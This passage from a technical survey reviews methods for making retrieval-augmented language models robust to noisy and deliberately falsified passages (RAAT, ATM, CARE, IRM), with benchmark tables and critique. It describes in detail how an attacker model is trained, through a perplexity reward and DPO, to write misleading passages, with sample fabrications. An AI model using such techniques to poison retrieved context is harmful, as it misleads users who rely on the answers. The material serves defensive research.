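Fang and colleagues built a dataset called RAG-Bench to train and test RAAT. They took 1,500 training questions and 1,000 test questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, for totals of 4,500 and 3,000, and set aside another 300 for validation. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes RAG-Bench as one of the first public datasets for testing the robustness of RAG.

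Each question had to have at least two gold passages among the ten retrieved, so the remaining questions are ones for which search works well. This requirement removed 49% of the test questions in Natural Questions, 48% in WebQuestions and 38% in TriviaQA. The counterfactual version needs the second gold passage because the program alters one passage, using a false answer supplied by ChatGPT, and leaves the other intact.

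A passage counts as gold if it is related to the question and a text search finds the answer in it. This test is rough because a passage can contain "1966" but not what happened that year, or can give the answer in different words. Sun and colleagues asked three people to judge whether the retrieved text in 100 examples contained the information needed to answer the question. Answer matching agreed with the majority on 76% of the examples, while GPT-4o agreed on 93%. Some RAG-Bench inputs may therefore lack a passage that supports the answer, and some distractors may contain the answer.

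### Results with a gold passage always present

Fang and colleagues compared RAAT with four other ways of fine-tuning the same model, Llama 2 7B. The figures are EM scores.

| Training | Gold only | With irrelevant passage | With distractor | With counterfactual passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.80 | 42.87 | 39.73 | 38.37 |
| Gold passage only | 74.03 | 72.73 | 66.33 | 65.40 |
| RetRobust mixture | 73.80 | 72.97 | 68.30 | 68.43 |
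| Top two search results | 73.40 | 74.80 | 69.10 | 65.67 |
| All four versions, fixed mixture | 80.17 | 81.20 | 78.33 | 79.23 |
| RAAT | 83.07 | 82.73 | 81.00 | 82.10 |

RAAT had the highest score in every column. Its accuracy on clean inputs was 83.07, compared with 74.03 for the model trained on gold passages, so these results show no trade-off between accuracy on clean inputs and resistance to noise.

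Some of the improvement over the untrained model comes from how the answers are worded. With only the gold passage, the untrained model's F1 was 65.56, almost 14 points above its EM, so many of its answers overlapped with the reference without matching it exactly. For RAAT, the gap was about 4 points. Fine-tuning of any kind teaches a model to answer in the short form that scores well on EM.

The comparison with RetRobust provides little evidence about adversarial training. The RetRobust baseline was trained on one randomly chosen version of each question, while RAAT had access to four. Its training mixture also contained no deliberately falsified passages, so the model was first exposed to them in the test.

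The fixed mixture is a much better comparison, because it uses the same four versions of every question. RAAT beat it by an average of 2.5 points of EM and 2.1 of F1, but the two models were about equally resistant to noise. Adding a counterfactual passage lowered the fixed-mixture model's score by 0.94 points and RAAT's by 0.97, and adding a distractor lowered them by 1.84 and 2.07. Training on the fixed mixture had already removed nearly all of the damage from false passages. RAAT answered more questions correctly in every setting, including the clean one, which looks more like better question answering in general than extra protection against noise.

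It also weakens the original argument for RAAT, that fixed mixtures need careful adjustment. This mixture gave each version an equal share and still came within 3.5 points of RAAT in every setting. RAAT itself requires choosing three weights.

Some of the rise in clean accuracy from 74.03 to 80.17 may come from extra practice on the same questions rather than from the noise. Four versions of 4,500 questions make 18,000 training examples, while the model trained on gold passages had only 4,500. Fang and colleagues do not include a gold-only model trained for four times as long.

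### Removing the penalty and the classifier

Fang and colleagues also trained RAAT without each of its two additions.

| Method | Gold only | With irrelevant passage | With distractor | With counterfactual passage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RAAT | 83.07 | 82.73 | 81.00 | 82.10 | 82.23 |
| No classifier | 82.77 | 82.27 | 80.63 | 81.20 | 81.71 |
| No gap penalty | 83.03 | 79.86 | 80.57 | 82.80 | 81.57 |

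Removing the gap penalty raised the score with counterfactual passages slightly, from 82.10 to 82.80, and lowered the score with irrelevant passages from 82.73 to 79.86. This fits the penalty's purpose, since irrelevant passages seldom produce the largest loss and the model rarely trains on them without it. The drop is surprisingly large, though, and Fang and colleagues do not explain it. Adding an irrelevant passage lowered this model's score by 3.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the model trained on gold passages alone.

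There is no sign that the negative weight on the smallest loss did damage. The gold-only score was 83.07 with the penalty and 83.03 without it.

The classifier added about half a point on average and the most, 0.9 points, on counterfactual passages. Each figure in the table is a single score on 3,000 questions, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Comparisons on the same questions are more precise, but a half-point difference could still be due to chance or to the random order of the training data.

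No experiment tests the central idea of training on the hardest version. Such a test would keep the classifier and the penalty but choose the version for each update at random. RAAT still scored almost two points more than the fixed mixture when either the classifier or the penalty was removed, so neither seems to account for the whole advantage. But no experiment removed both, so it remains unclear how much choosing the hardest version contributes.

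### How the model might choose the true passage

When one passage gives the answer as Steve Burton and the other gives it as John Wayne, nothing in the question shows which is right. Yet the RAAT-trained model's score drops by only about a point when the false passage is present, so the model must have some way to distinguish the two passages.

Memory can explain only part of this. Sun and colleagues counted a fact as known only if Llama 2 7B got it right from memory ten times out of ten. By that test, the model knew the answers to 7% of the questions in Natural Questions, 14% in WebQuestions and 29% in TriviaQA. The share is probably higher in RAG-Bench, because facts that are easy to find are often well known. A vague memory may also be enough to choose between two names, even if the model couldn't produce the right one unaided. Even so, the gap between these percentages and a score of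 82 suggests that the model relies heavily on clues in the text.

The model could use several clues to tell which passages are false. A substituted name may clash with the rest of its passage, as in one where the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. ChatGPT wrote the false answers for both the training and the test questions, so they may share patterns that the model can learn to recognize. Fang and colleagues also do not say whether they shuffled the passages. If the gold passage always came first, the model could learn to trust the first passage. False passages made by a different method would contain different clues or none.

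Fang and colleagues looked inside the network for evidence that it recognizes noise. They took the list of numbers each model uses to represent the last token of an input and plotted these lists in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. For the models trained on gold passages and on the RetRobust mixture, the four versions were poorly separated. For RAAT, inputs with a counterfactual passage formed a distinct group, while the other three versions stayed close to each other.

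The classifier was trained to produce this separation, which does not show that the model can identify the false passage. The labels describe the whole input, so a classifier can recognize the counterfactual version just by detecting that the two passages disagree.

### When no passage has the answer

Every training and test input in RAG-Bench contains a gold passage. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model chooses between passages when one of them is right. It can't test whether the model falls back on its memory when all the passages are useless, or declines to answer when its memory fails too.

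There is also reason to expect such training to do harm in these cases, just as training only on gold passages harmed Llama 2 13B in experiments by Shen and colleagues.

Sun and colleagues tested RAAT with ordinary search results, using three passages per question whether or not any of them had the answer. They drew 3,000 questions from the same three datasets and sorted them by what the untrained model knew and what the passages contained.

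| Measure | Untrained Llama 2 7B | RAAT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when only memory was right | 85.8% | 76.3% |
| Correct when only context was right | 49.9% | 61.7% |
| Declined to answer when neither was right | 0% | 0% |
| Correct on all questions | 42.2% | 46.2% |

RAAT ignored good evidence less often but trusted bad evidence more often. The result was a net gain on these questions because those where only the context was right far outnumbered those where only the model's memory was right. If the sample had the same proportions as the full test sets, only memory was right on about 220 questions and only the context on about 1,300. RAAT would then have lost roughly 20 answers in the first group and gained roughly 150 in the second.

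RetRobust did better at resisting bad passages, probably because many of its training inputs contain no gold passage. In the same study, it raised Llama 2 13B from 82.1% to 90.0% when only the model's memory was right, and from 40.7% to 44.5% when only the context was right. However, the models differ in size, and Sun and colleagues ran each test only once. They also defined "memory right" by the model's answers before fine-tuning, so if fine-tuning makes the model forget a fact, the loss appears as a failure to resist noise. This should have lowered RetRobust's score too, but the score still rose.

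Some of RAAT's over-trust in context depended on the prompt. Sun and colleagues added three worked examples, two with a correct answer and one in which the model declines to answer. RAAT's score where only its memory was right then recovered to 84.4%, while its score where only the context was right fell slightly, to 60.2%. The model had evidently kept most of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. It still never declined to answer, despite the example of declining.

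Several other methods that Sun and colleagues tried did get RAAT to decline to answer. For example, when they asked each question ten times and accepted an answer only if it came up more than five times, RAAT declined on 16.3% of the questions that neither its memory nor the context could answer. Further training on preference pairs, including some in which "I don't know" was preferred to a guess, raised the figure to 65.0%. After this training, the model also declined on questions it could have answered, and its accuracy fell to 68.9% when only memory was right and 52.8% when only context was right.

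RAAT's benefits have not carried over well to other kinds of question. In tests by Sun and colleagues, it answered 46.8% of PubMedQA's biomedical questions correctly, compared with 50.7% for the untrained model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, RAAT scored 26.7% and the untrained model scored 27.1%. Ding and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the top five search results and found that RAAT performed about as well as RetRobust on average.

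Sun and colleagues also used the ConFiQA dataset, in which original passages counted as correct context and counterfactual ones as incorrect. On questions that either memory or context could answer, the model trained with RAAT was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 75.8% without that training. The gain was only 3.7 points, although RAAT had nearly eliminated the harm from counterfactual passages on RAG-Bench, where a true passage always accompanied the false one.

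## ATM and its successors: training against an opponent that writes false passages

RAAT picks the worst of four prepared versions of each question, so training gets no harder once a model can handle those passages. A second language model can keep writing new false passages, and it can train on the results of its earlier attempts to target the answering model's weaknesses as they change. But the search for the worst case is then no longer complete, because no program can try every passage a language model might write.

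### Spotting altered documents

*Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studied contradictory documents without an adaptive opponent. Both fine-tuned models and models given only worked examples in the prompt performed badly when some of the retrieved documents contradicted others.

Researchers have also tested explicit checks for false documents. They trained a classifier to recognize altered documents and, separately, prompted GPT-3.5 to look for misleading ones. Both methods made the answers more robust. The researchers also combined the two by adding the classifier's predictions to GPT-3.5's prompt.

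This task is harder than RAAT's, whose classifier labels the whole input. But a classifier can still rely on the traces that one method of alteration leaves, and an opponent that writes whole passages may not leave the same traces.

### How the attacker in ATM learns to mislead

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, set two language models of 7 billion parameters against each other. The attacker, a Mistral model, writes false passages, and the generator, Llama 2 7B, answers questions. The attacker's prompt tells it to play a spreader of misinformation and gives it the question and one highly ranked passage to imitate. It writes several passages d′ per question. A simple program adds them to the retrieved passages D and shuffles the result:

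D′ = shuffle(D ∪ {d′<sub>1</sub>, …, d′<sub>n</sub>}).

All the retrieved passages stay in the list, so if one of them holds the answer, it is still there after the attack.

The attacker's reward is the generator's perplexity on the correct answer a when it sees only the false passage:

r(q, d′) = exp( −(1/|a|) Σ<sub>t</sub> log P<sub>G</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | a<sub>&lt;t</sub>, q, d′) ).

This is e raised to the power of the loss that RAAT computes. If the generator gives each token of the correct answer a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and if the passage cuts that to 10%, it is 10. The attacker A should raise this reward without drifting far from the original model A<sub>ref</sub>:

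max<sub>A</sub> E[ r(q, d′) ] − β KL(A ‖ A<sub>ref</sub>).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Without the KL penalty, the attacker might learn to write gibberish that raises the perplexity.

In practice, Zhu and colleagues use DPO. Of the false passages for each question, the one with the highest perplexity is the winner and the one with the lowest is the loser. The attacker then minimizes

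L<sub>A</sub> = −log σ( β log [A(d′<sub>win</sub>) / A<sub>ref</sub>(d′<sub>win</sub>)] − β log [A(d′<sub>lose</sub>) / A<sub>ref</sub>(d′<sub>lose</sub>)] ),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the attacker becomes more likely to write passages like the winner and less likely to write passages like the loser.

In one example, the question is which character Natalie Portman played in *Star Wars*, and the correct answer is Padmé Amidala. In an early pair, both passages claim that she had a secret second role. The losing passage also mentions "Padmé Amidala", which makes the correct answer easy to produce, while the winning passage says only "Queen Amidala". In a later round, the winning passage denies that she played Amidala and gives her role as Satine Kryze. The attacker also generated "Padmé Amidicla". This misspelling would hardly mislead a reader,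 but it may earn a high reward because the perplexity is computed for the exact reference answer.

The reward is also limited because the generator sees only the false passage during scoring, so the attacker learns what works when nothing contradicts it. In training and testing, the generator sees false passages alongside retrieved ones, and the passage that is most damaging alone may not be the most damaging when the generator can compare it with the truth.

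### Keeping the answer steady

The generator has two aims, to answer correctly from the attacked list and to give much the same answer as it would from the clean one. Zhu and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as

G(a | q, D′) − dist[ G(a | q, D), G(a | q, D′) ],

where G is the probability the generator gives the correct answer. The loss they actually minimize is

L<sub>G</sub> = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(a<sub>t</sub> | a<sub>&lt;t</sub>, q, D′) + α Σ<sub>t</sub> KL[ P(· | a<sub>&lt;t</sub>, q, D) ‖ P(· | a<sub>&lt;t</sub>, q, D′) ],

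with α = 0.2. The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the attacked list. The second compares the whole range of possible next tokens under the two lists, using KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p log(p/p′), which is zero when they are identical.

Suppose the answer is a single token. With the clean list, the generator assigns 80% probability to the right name, 10% to a false name and 10% to everything else. After the attack, it assigns 40% to the right name and 50% to the false one. The first term is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. The divergence is 0.8 ln 2 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.39, and adds 0.08 after weighting.

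It is easier to see what the second term does by combining it with the first. If the clean prediction p stays fixed, the loss is lowest when the prediction from the attacked list is

p′ = (reference answer + α p) / (1 + α).

With α = 0.2, the generator is in effect training towards a target that is five sixths the reference answer and one sixth its own answer from the clean list. The two terms reinforce each other if its own answer was right, but if it was wrong, the target keeps some of the error.

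### One round of training

Before adversarial training starts, Zhu and colleagues fine-tune the generator on ordinary retrieved passages and three additional tasks: answering from one passage, answering without any passages, and identifying the passage that contains the answer. They do not prepare the attacker this way. Each round of adversarial training then has four steps.

1. The attacker writes several false passages for every question.
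2. The generator's perplexity gives each passage a score.
3. The attacker trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring passage for each question.
4. The generator trains on the retrieved passages mixed with the false ones from step 1.

In the published algorithm, the attacker writes the passages for step 4 before its own update in step 3. The generator therefore trains against an attacker that has not yet adapted in the first round, and the attacker's adaptation can affect the generator's training only from the second round.

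The training questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. Zhu and colleagues updated all the weights of both models on sixteen large GPUs. They list the long training time as a limitation.

### Results when half the passages are false

Each test question came with the five top-ranked Wikipedia passages and five false ones written by Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from the same company as the attacker. The figures are exact-match (EM) scores.

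| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 23.55 | 29.62 | 8.46 |
| RetRobust (13B) | 47.26 | 58.39 | 38.05 |
| RAAT (7B) | 48.06 | 60.64 | 45.08 |
| ATM before the first round | 46.26 | 57.81 | 44.93 |
| ATM after round 1 | 49.53 | 57.83 | 46.51 |
| ATM after round 2 | 54.21 | 59.77 | 47.28 |
| ATM after round 3 | 53.74 | 58.15 | 47.35 |

The untrained model's scores are low partly because its answers are long. On WebQuestions, the correct answer appeared somewhere in 38% of its outputs. Preparation alone brought ATM close to RetRobust and RAAT, before any training on the attacker's false passages. Two rounds of adversarial training then added 8.0 points on Natural Questions but only about 2 on each of the other datasets, and RAAT still had the highest EM on TriviaQA. The third round improved only the WebQuestions score, and only slightly.

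On Natural Questions, the first round of training, against an attacker that had not yet adapted, added 3.3 points, and the second, against the adapted attacker, added 4.7. The larger gain may show that adaptation helps, but it could also come from the extra training. Zhu and colleagues do not report the control that would separate the two, which is the same number of rounds against an attacker that never changes.

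They did vary the weight α on keeping the answer steady. These are EM scores on Natural Questions, starting from 46.26.

| α | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.21 | 46.88 | 48.06 |
| 0.1 | 50.98 | 53.39 | 52.97 |
| 0.2 | 49.53 | 54.21 | 53.74 |
| 0.5 | 45.52 | 44.36 | 41.70 |

Without the steadiness term, three rounds against an adaptive attacker added less than 2 points, so most of ATM's improvement on this dataset depended on that term. On TriviaQA and WebQuestions, the best round with α = 0.2 beat the best round without the term by only 1.0 and 1.8 points. Giving the term too much weight did harm, perhaps because a third of the training target at α = 0.5 is the generator's own answer, and its mistakes carried over from each round to the next.

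Shuffling also helped. After one round, the full method had an F1 of 58.9 on Natural Questions. The score was 56.7 without shuffling and 54.4 without false passages, and the latter is lower than before the round began. Zhu and colleagues suggest that shuffling makes the training lists more varied. It also removes position as a clue to which passages are false.

The generator has another clue, because the false passages may disagree with each other. The attacker writes each one separately, and Zhu and colleagues chose settings that encourage variety, so five false passages may well name five different people. A generator could do well by looking for the answer that more than one passage supports, but this habit would mislead it if an opponent planted the same lie five times. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), which proposes a search system that adopts ATM, partly addresses this weakness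 by letting the attacker duplicate passages as well as shuffle them.

The attacker got stronger from round to round. When the generator was given only a false passage, its loss on the correct answer rose each round, even though the generator was training too. So later generators were no better at answering from memory when they were given only the attacker's newest false passages.

### Other writers, other questions and clean lists

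Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with false passages from two more models. The table averages their EM scores over the same three datasets.

| Writer of the false passages | RetRobust (13B) | ATM before the first round | ATM after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47.9 | 49.7 | 53.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 52.0 | 50.3 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.8 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

ATM's training helped against all three writers, by 2.7 to 4.1 points, so the generator had not merely memorized patterns in its own attacker's passages. But its lead over RetRobust shrank from almost 6 points to about 1. On Natural Questions with passages by Llama 3 70B, RetRobust scored 49.1 and ATM 44.1. RetRobust has nearly twice as many parameters, but its training included no deliberately false passages. The comparison does not include RAAT.

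These tests vary which language model writes the false passages more than they vary the kind of falsehood. Every false passage is still a complete fabrication. A true passage with one altered number, as with the olanzapine doses in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, is a different problem, and so is a set of passages that all repeat the same falsehood.

The evidence on clean passages comes from a test that gave each model ten passages, of which zero to nine were false. ATM did about as well as the other robust models when few passages were false, and better when many were. These results show no sign that its resistance to false passages lowers its accuracy on clean lists. Scores at the highest counts are harder to interpret. Nine false passages leave only one retrieved passage, so scores fall both because there is more false information and because there is less evidence.

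Zhu and colleagues do not sort their results by what the generator knew from memory. The nearest substitute is PopQA, a question set they kept out of the training data, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. ATM's EM on PopQA was 34.1 before the first round, then 42.1, 37.6 and 40.2 after the three rounds, while RetRobust scored 37.7. The training clearly helped, but the second round, which was the best on Natural Questions, was the worst of the three on PopQA. The gain could come from trusting true passages more or from trusting false ones less, and the overall score doesn't show which.

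### When the added passage is the correct one

Keeping an answer steady when new passages are added makes sense only if they don't change the right answer. ATM's training guarantees this, because it keeps every retrieved passage in the list and adds only passages meant to mislead.

A search engine offers no such guarantee. Suppose five retrieved articles name a company's former chief executive and a sixth, published this morning, names the successor. To a model, this can look exactly like an ATM attack, in which one added passage contradicts an otherwise consistent list. If the model has learned to keep its answer in such cases, it will give the former chief executive's name.

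The loss penalizes this justified change even more than the harmful one in the earlier example, because the penalty depends only on how far the prediction moves. Suppose the generator gives the old name 80% and the new name 10% without the sixth article. With the article, these probabilities are swapped. The divergence is 0.8 ln 8 + 0.1 ln(1/8), or 1.46, compared with 0.39 for the harmful change.

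The first term of the loss can correct this if the training data include such cases with the new name as the reference answer. At α = 0.2, the best prediction would then give the new name a probability of 85%, so the formula allows the model to change its answer, but ATM's data contain no examples that require it to. Adding true passages to lists that lack the answer would supply such examples, and would also show whether the trained generator still updates when it should. None of the tests by Zhu and colleagues does this.

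Shen and colleagues avoided the problem by defining robustness to require an unchanged answer only when the context does not contain the right answer. Applying that condition in training requires knowing which passages are true, and this is known in ATM because its opponent writes the false ones.

### Rewarding accuracy instead of steadiness

Changing an answer matters most in multi-step retrieval, where a system searches, reads and searches again, and the decisive passage may come last. A false passage near the start can also misdirect every later search. In *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) bring an adaptive opponent into this setting. They argue that supervised fine-tuning on noise prepared in advance is not adaptive enough for long, complicated contexts.

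Their method, CARE, uses a reward model R that judges whether a response is accurate. The opponent alters the context to lower R, and the answering model trains by reinforcement learning to raise it. In outline, with θ for the answering model's weights, this is

max<sub>θ</sub> min<sub>D′</sub> R(q, answer<sub>θ</sub>(q, D′)),

which is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues with a reward in place of a loss. The opponent improves its passages with "text gradients". In this technique, a language model writes a criticism of a text, which then guides the next revision, so words do the job that numerical gradients do in ordinary training.

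The two sides take turns, and the samples go from easy to hard, which Ren and colleagues say keeps the optimization smooth. Starting with the hardest passages could stall reinforcement learning, because a model that fails every attempt has no better answer to learn from. Ren and colleagues report that CARE outperformed existing methods on several multi-step benchmarks under more than one kind of noise.

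A reward for accuracy does not penalize a model merely for changing its answer. If a later passage corrects an earlier one, the model is rewarded for following it, whereas ATM's second term would discourage this. But if every passage the opponent changes becomes false, the model can learn that a passage that disagrees with the others is always wrong, and the reward will never correct this. The reward model may also be a weak point, because the opponent can lower R either by misleading the answering model or by finding contexts in which the reward model misjudges a correct response.

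Other recent methods use reinforcement learning to train models to handle noise, but without an opponent. *ARMOR* (2026) describes several, including R3-RAG, which rewards a model for checking the relevance of documents at each step, and EviNote-RAG, which has the model write notes on the evidence before it answers and rewards the quality of those notes. RAG-RL varies the difficulty of the training examples, as CARE does, but follows a fixed schedule.

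*Adversarial Yet Cooperative* (2026) uses the opponent to criticize reasoning instead of writing false passages. One model reasons from the retrieved passages, and a second criticizes its logic. The rationale is that a reward for the final answer alone carries too little information about the steps that led to it. Both models learn from a reward that combines observable signals with the model's own uncertainty, without a separate scoring model. This criticism could catch an answer that the passages do not support. A false passage that states its answer plainly is harder to catch, and the entailment filter of Yoran and colleagues has the same weakness.

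## Whether stronger models still need robust training

Most of the evidence for RetRobust, RAAT and ATM comes from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Newer models may handle noise well enough without such training. RetRobust barely improved Llama 3 8B in Kim and Park's tests, and Ding and colleagues checked whether the same is true of robust training in general.

They fine-tuned older and newer models of about the same size and tested them on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and HotpotQA. One retriever searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for every experiment, and every model received the top five passages at test time. Only the training differed. The recipes were:

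- gold only: one gold passage, leaving out any question with no gold passage in the top 20 results
- gold if available: one gold passage, or the top result if there was none
- top result: the highest-ranked passage, whether or not it had the answer
- random result: one passage picked at random from the question's own search results
- irrelevant: a passage from another question's results
- the RetRobust mixture
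- RAAT
- invariant risk minimization (IRM)

A "random result" is still a search result for the right question, so it is usually on topic and may well contain the answer. That makes it much milder noise than the random passages Yoran and colleagues used, which came from other questions.

### Invariant risk minimization

IRM trains a model in several environments at once and looks for a way of answering that works equally well in all of them. In RAG, an environment is a kind of retrieval, such as gold passages, ordinary search results or noise. A habit like copying the first name in the passage lowers the loss with gold passages and raises it with noise, so it shows up as a spread between environments. Ding and colleagues use a version from work by David Krueger and others in 2021, which penalizes the spread directly:

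L<sub>IRM</sub> = Σ<sub>e</sub> R<sub>e</sub> + β Var(R<sub>1</sub>, …, R<sub>m</sub>),

where R<sub>e</sub> is the average loss in environment e and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The four losses from the RAAT example, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2, add up to 3.0 and have a variance of 0.1025, so with β = 1 the total loss is 3.1025. In its gradient, the four losses have weights of 0.825, 0.875, 1.075 and 1.225. The hardest environment counts about 1.5 times as much as the easiest, but the model still learns from all four. RAAT's answer-writing loss would ignore the two in the middle.

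### Old and new models compared

The figures are EM scores averaged over the four datasets. Ding and colleagues did not report RAAT results for the two Qwen models.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 34.78 | 29.98 | 32.96 |
| Gold only | 35.62 | 41.36 | 36.23 | 38.36 |
| Gold if available | 39.34 | 46.01 | 38.68 | 40.75 |
| Top result | 41.66 | 49.15 | 39.33 | 41.16 |
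| Random result | 41.07 | 48.30 | 39.40 | 40.72 |
| Irrelevant | 39.82 | 45.87 | 38.27 | 39.72 |
| RetRobust mixture | 40.74 | 47.82 | 40.04 | 41.30 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 | – | – |
| IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 | 37.73 | 40.56 |

On Llama 2, IRM beat every other training recipe by at least 5 points. On Llama 3, training on the plain top result did best, with IRM 2.3 points behind it and RAAT 4.8 behind. IRM scored only 0.14 points higher on Llama 3 than on Llama 2, while every other recipe gained between 3.7 and 7.5 points.

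IRM's lead on Llama 2 is less certain than it looks because it depends partly on WebQuestions, a test set of only 278 questions that counts for a quarter of the average. Each of the other test sets has more than 7,000 questions. IRM answered 150 of the 278 correctly, and the next best recipe answered 118. Without WebQuestions, IRM averages 44.3 and RetRobust 42.2, so the lead falls to about 2 points.

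To explain why the penalty helps an old model but holds back a new one, Ding and colleagues suggest that once a model is robust, the extra constraint interferes with learning from clean and relevant passages. They do not test this hypothesis. It would fit the IRM formula, which shifts weight away from the environments the model finds easy. Testing it would require scoring the models separately on clean passages, but this comparison uses only the mixed top five.

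Newer models may still need fine-tuning. Training on the top result raised Llama 3 from 34.78 to 49.15, although part of that gain, as with RAAT, came from learning to word answers as the metric expects. The clearest sign of this effect is that untrained Llama 2 scored zero on WebQuestions by EM but 13.08 by F1. Ding and colleagues interpret Llama 2's rise from 3.30 to 30.67 on HotpotQA after training with gold passages as a sign of resistance to noise, but any training on short answers would have produced much of that rise.

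### How much the gap shrank

To summarize the trend, Ding and colleagues report the gain from the worst recipe to the best:

gain = (best − worst) / worst.

This is a relative gain, not a difference in points. For the Llama models, the published row also leaves out the gold-only recipe, although the corresponding row for the Qwen models includes it. Some cells don't follow from the scores at all. On Natural Questions the row has Llama 2's gain as 21.87%, but the scores give 17.6% without the gold-only recipe and 33.4% with it. Recomputing the averages with every trained model included gives this:

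| Model | Best recipe | Worst recipe | Difference in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | IRM | Gold only | 11.1 | 31.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Top result | Gold only | 7.8 | 18.8% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | RetRobust mixture | Gold only | 3.8 | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RetRobust mixture | Gold only | 2.9 | 7.7% |

Measured in points, the gap shrank by about a third in the Llama family and a quarter in the Qwen family, short of the dramatic drop that Ding and colleagues describe. The gold-only recipe belongs in the comparison because it is the naive approach that robust training is meant to improve on. It was the worst recipe for the newer models too. It may have taught the models to over-trust passages, as in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, though it also had fewer training questions.

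The paper's most prominent example is TriviaQA, where the gain falls from 14.65% on Llama 2 to 4.36% on Llama 3. Those figures come from a comparison of four recipes that leaves out RAAT. With RAAT included, the gain on Llama 3 is 11.7%.

This example has another problem. Ding and colleagues trained the same models on HotpotQA and tested them on the other three datasets. With all four recipes, Llama 2 did better on TriviaQA after training on HotpotQA than after training on TriviaQA itself. With the random-result recipe, for instance, it scored 60.42 instead of 52.72. The best recipe's gain over the worst was then only 3.1%, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3. So most of the difference between the recipes on Llama 2 disappeared when the training questions changed, and the older model hadn't needed a more sophisticated recipe.

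### From half a billion to 72 billion parameters

Ding and colleagues then compared four of the recipes, including the top result and the RetRobust mixture, on models of many sizes. The table shows EM scores on Natural Questions, and the last column is the difference between the best and worst of the four.

| Model | Gold if available | Random result | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.32 | 16.27 | 3.1 |
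| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.61 | 24.63 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.08 | 29.34 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.52 | 43.87 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35.29 | 36.09 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.23 | 40.39 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.80 | 43.71 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.86 | 39.95 | 1.1 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that models of up to 3 billion parameters learn more from gold passages, while larger models learn more from random results. That is roughly right, but Llama 3 70B is an exception on this dataset, and most of the differences are around one point. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the gap between recipes closes from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and then stays about the same, so the choice of recipe doesn't matter steadily less as models get larger.

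Training on the top retrieved result seems a safe default, since it scored within 1.4 points of the best recipe on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA at every model size. The comparison omits RAAT and IRM, however, so the finding that adversarial penalties stop helping depends on results from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Three proposed explanations

The first explanation is calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ding and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. On HotpotQA, without robust training, Llama 2 was more confident when wrong (95.8%) than when right (93.8%). Llama 3 was less confident when wrong (91.3% against 97.5%), so its confidence was a better guide to which answers were right. But 91.3% confidence in wrong answers is still poor calibration, and simple training helped Llama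 3 too. After training on random results, its confidence was 96.5% when right and 83.6% when wrong, which widened the gap from 6.2 to 12.9 percentage points.

The second is transfer. After training on HotpotQA, the simple recipes did about as well as IRM on the other datasets, mostly within a point. This was already true of Llama 2, so it supports simple training in general more than it explains why newer models need less.

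Ding and colleagues plotted each layer's attention to each passage while a model answered one question. In layers 9 to 16, models trained with IRM, the top result or a random result concentrated their attention on the passage with the answer, and the untrained model did not. One question is weak evidence for a general claim about attention, and the researchers say that the precise mechanisms remain unclear.

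### Ordinary search results and misleading ones

All these test passages came from an ordinary search of Wikipedia. Nobody had altered them to state a wrong answer, so the noise consisted mainly of distractors. The results therefore don't show how well ATM resists planted falsehoods, which is its main purpose.

*On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the paper, added a harder test using RAGuard. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built this benchmark to test models on misleading and conflicting evidence from areas such as politics, where sources often frame information selectively. The gain from the worst training recipe to the best was 21.45% on Llama 2 7B and 1.92% on Llama 3 8B, so the choice of recipe evidently mattered little for the newer model even on this test. The small gain doesn't show that Llama 3 resists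 misleading evidence, because it would be just as small if every recipe handled such evidence equally badly.

Researchers still train models against distractors. *PrismRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes models on gold evidence mixed with subtle distractors, and also trains them to plan and explain their reasoning. Its choice of passages is closer to RetRobust's than to RAAT's.

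### What untrained models do with search results

A more direct way to find out whether newer models need robust training is to test them without it. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave eleven models 1,500 questions with between 5 and 100 Wikipedia passages, in three different orders. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three scores measured robustness:

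- the no-degradation rate, or how often the answer with passages was at least as good as the answer from memory
- size robustness, or how often adding passages left the answer at least as good as with any smaller number
- order robustness, which is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the score across the three orders

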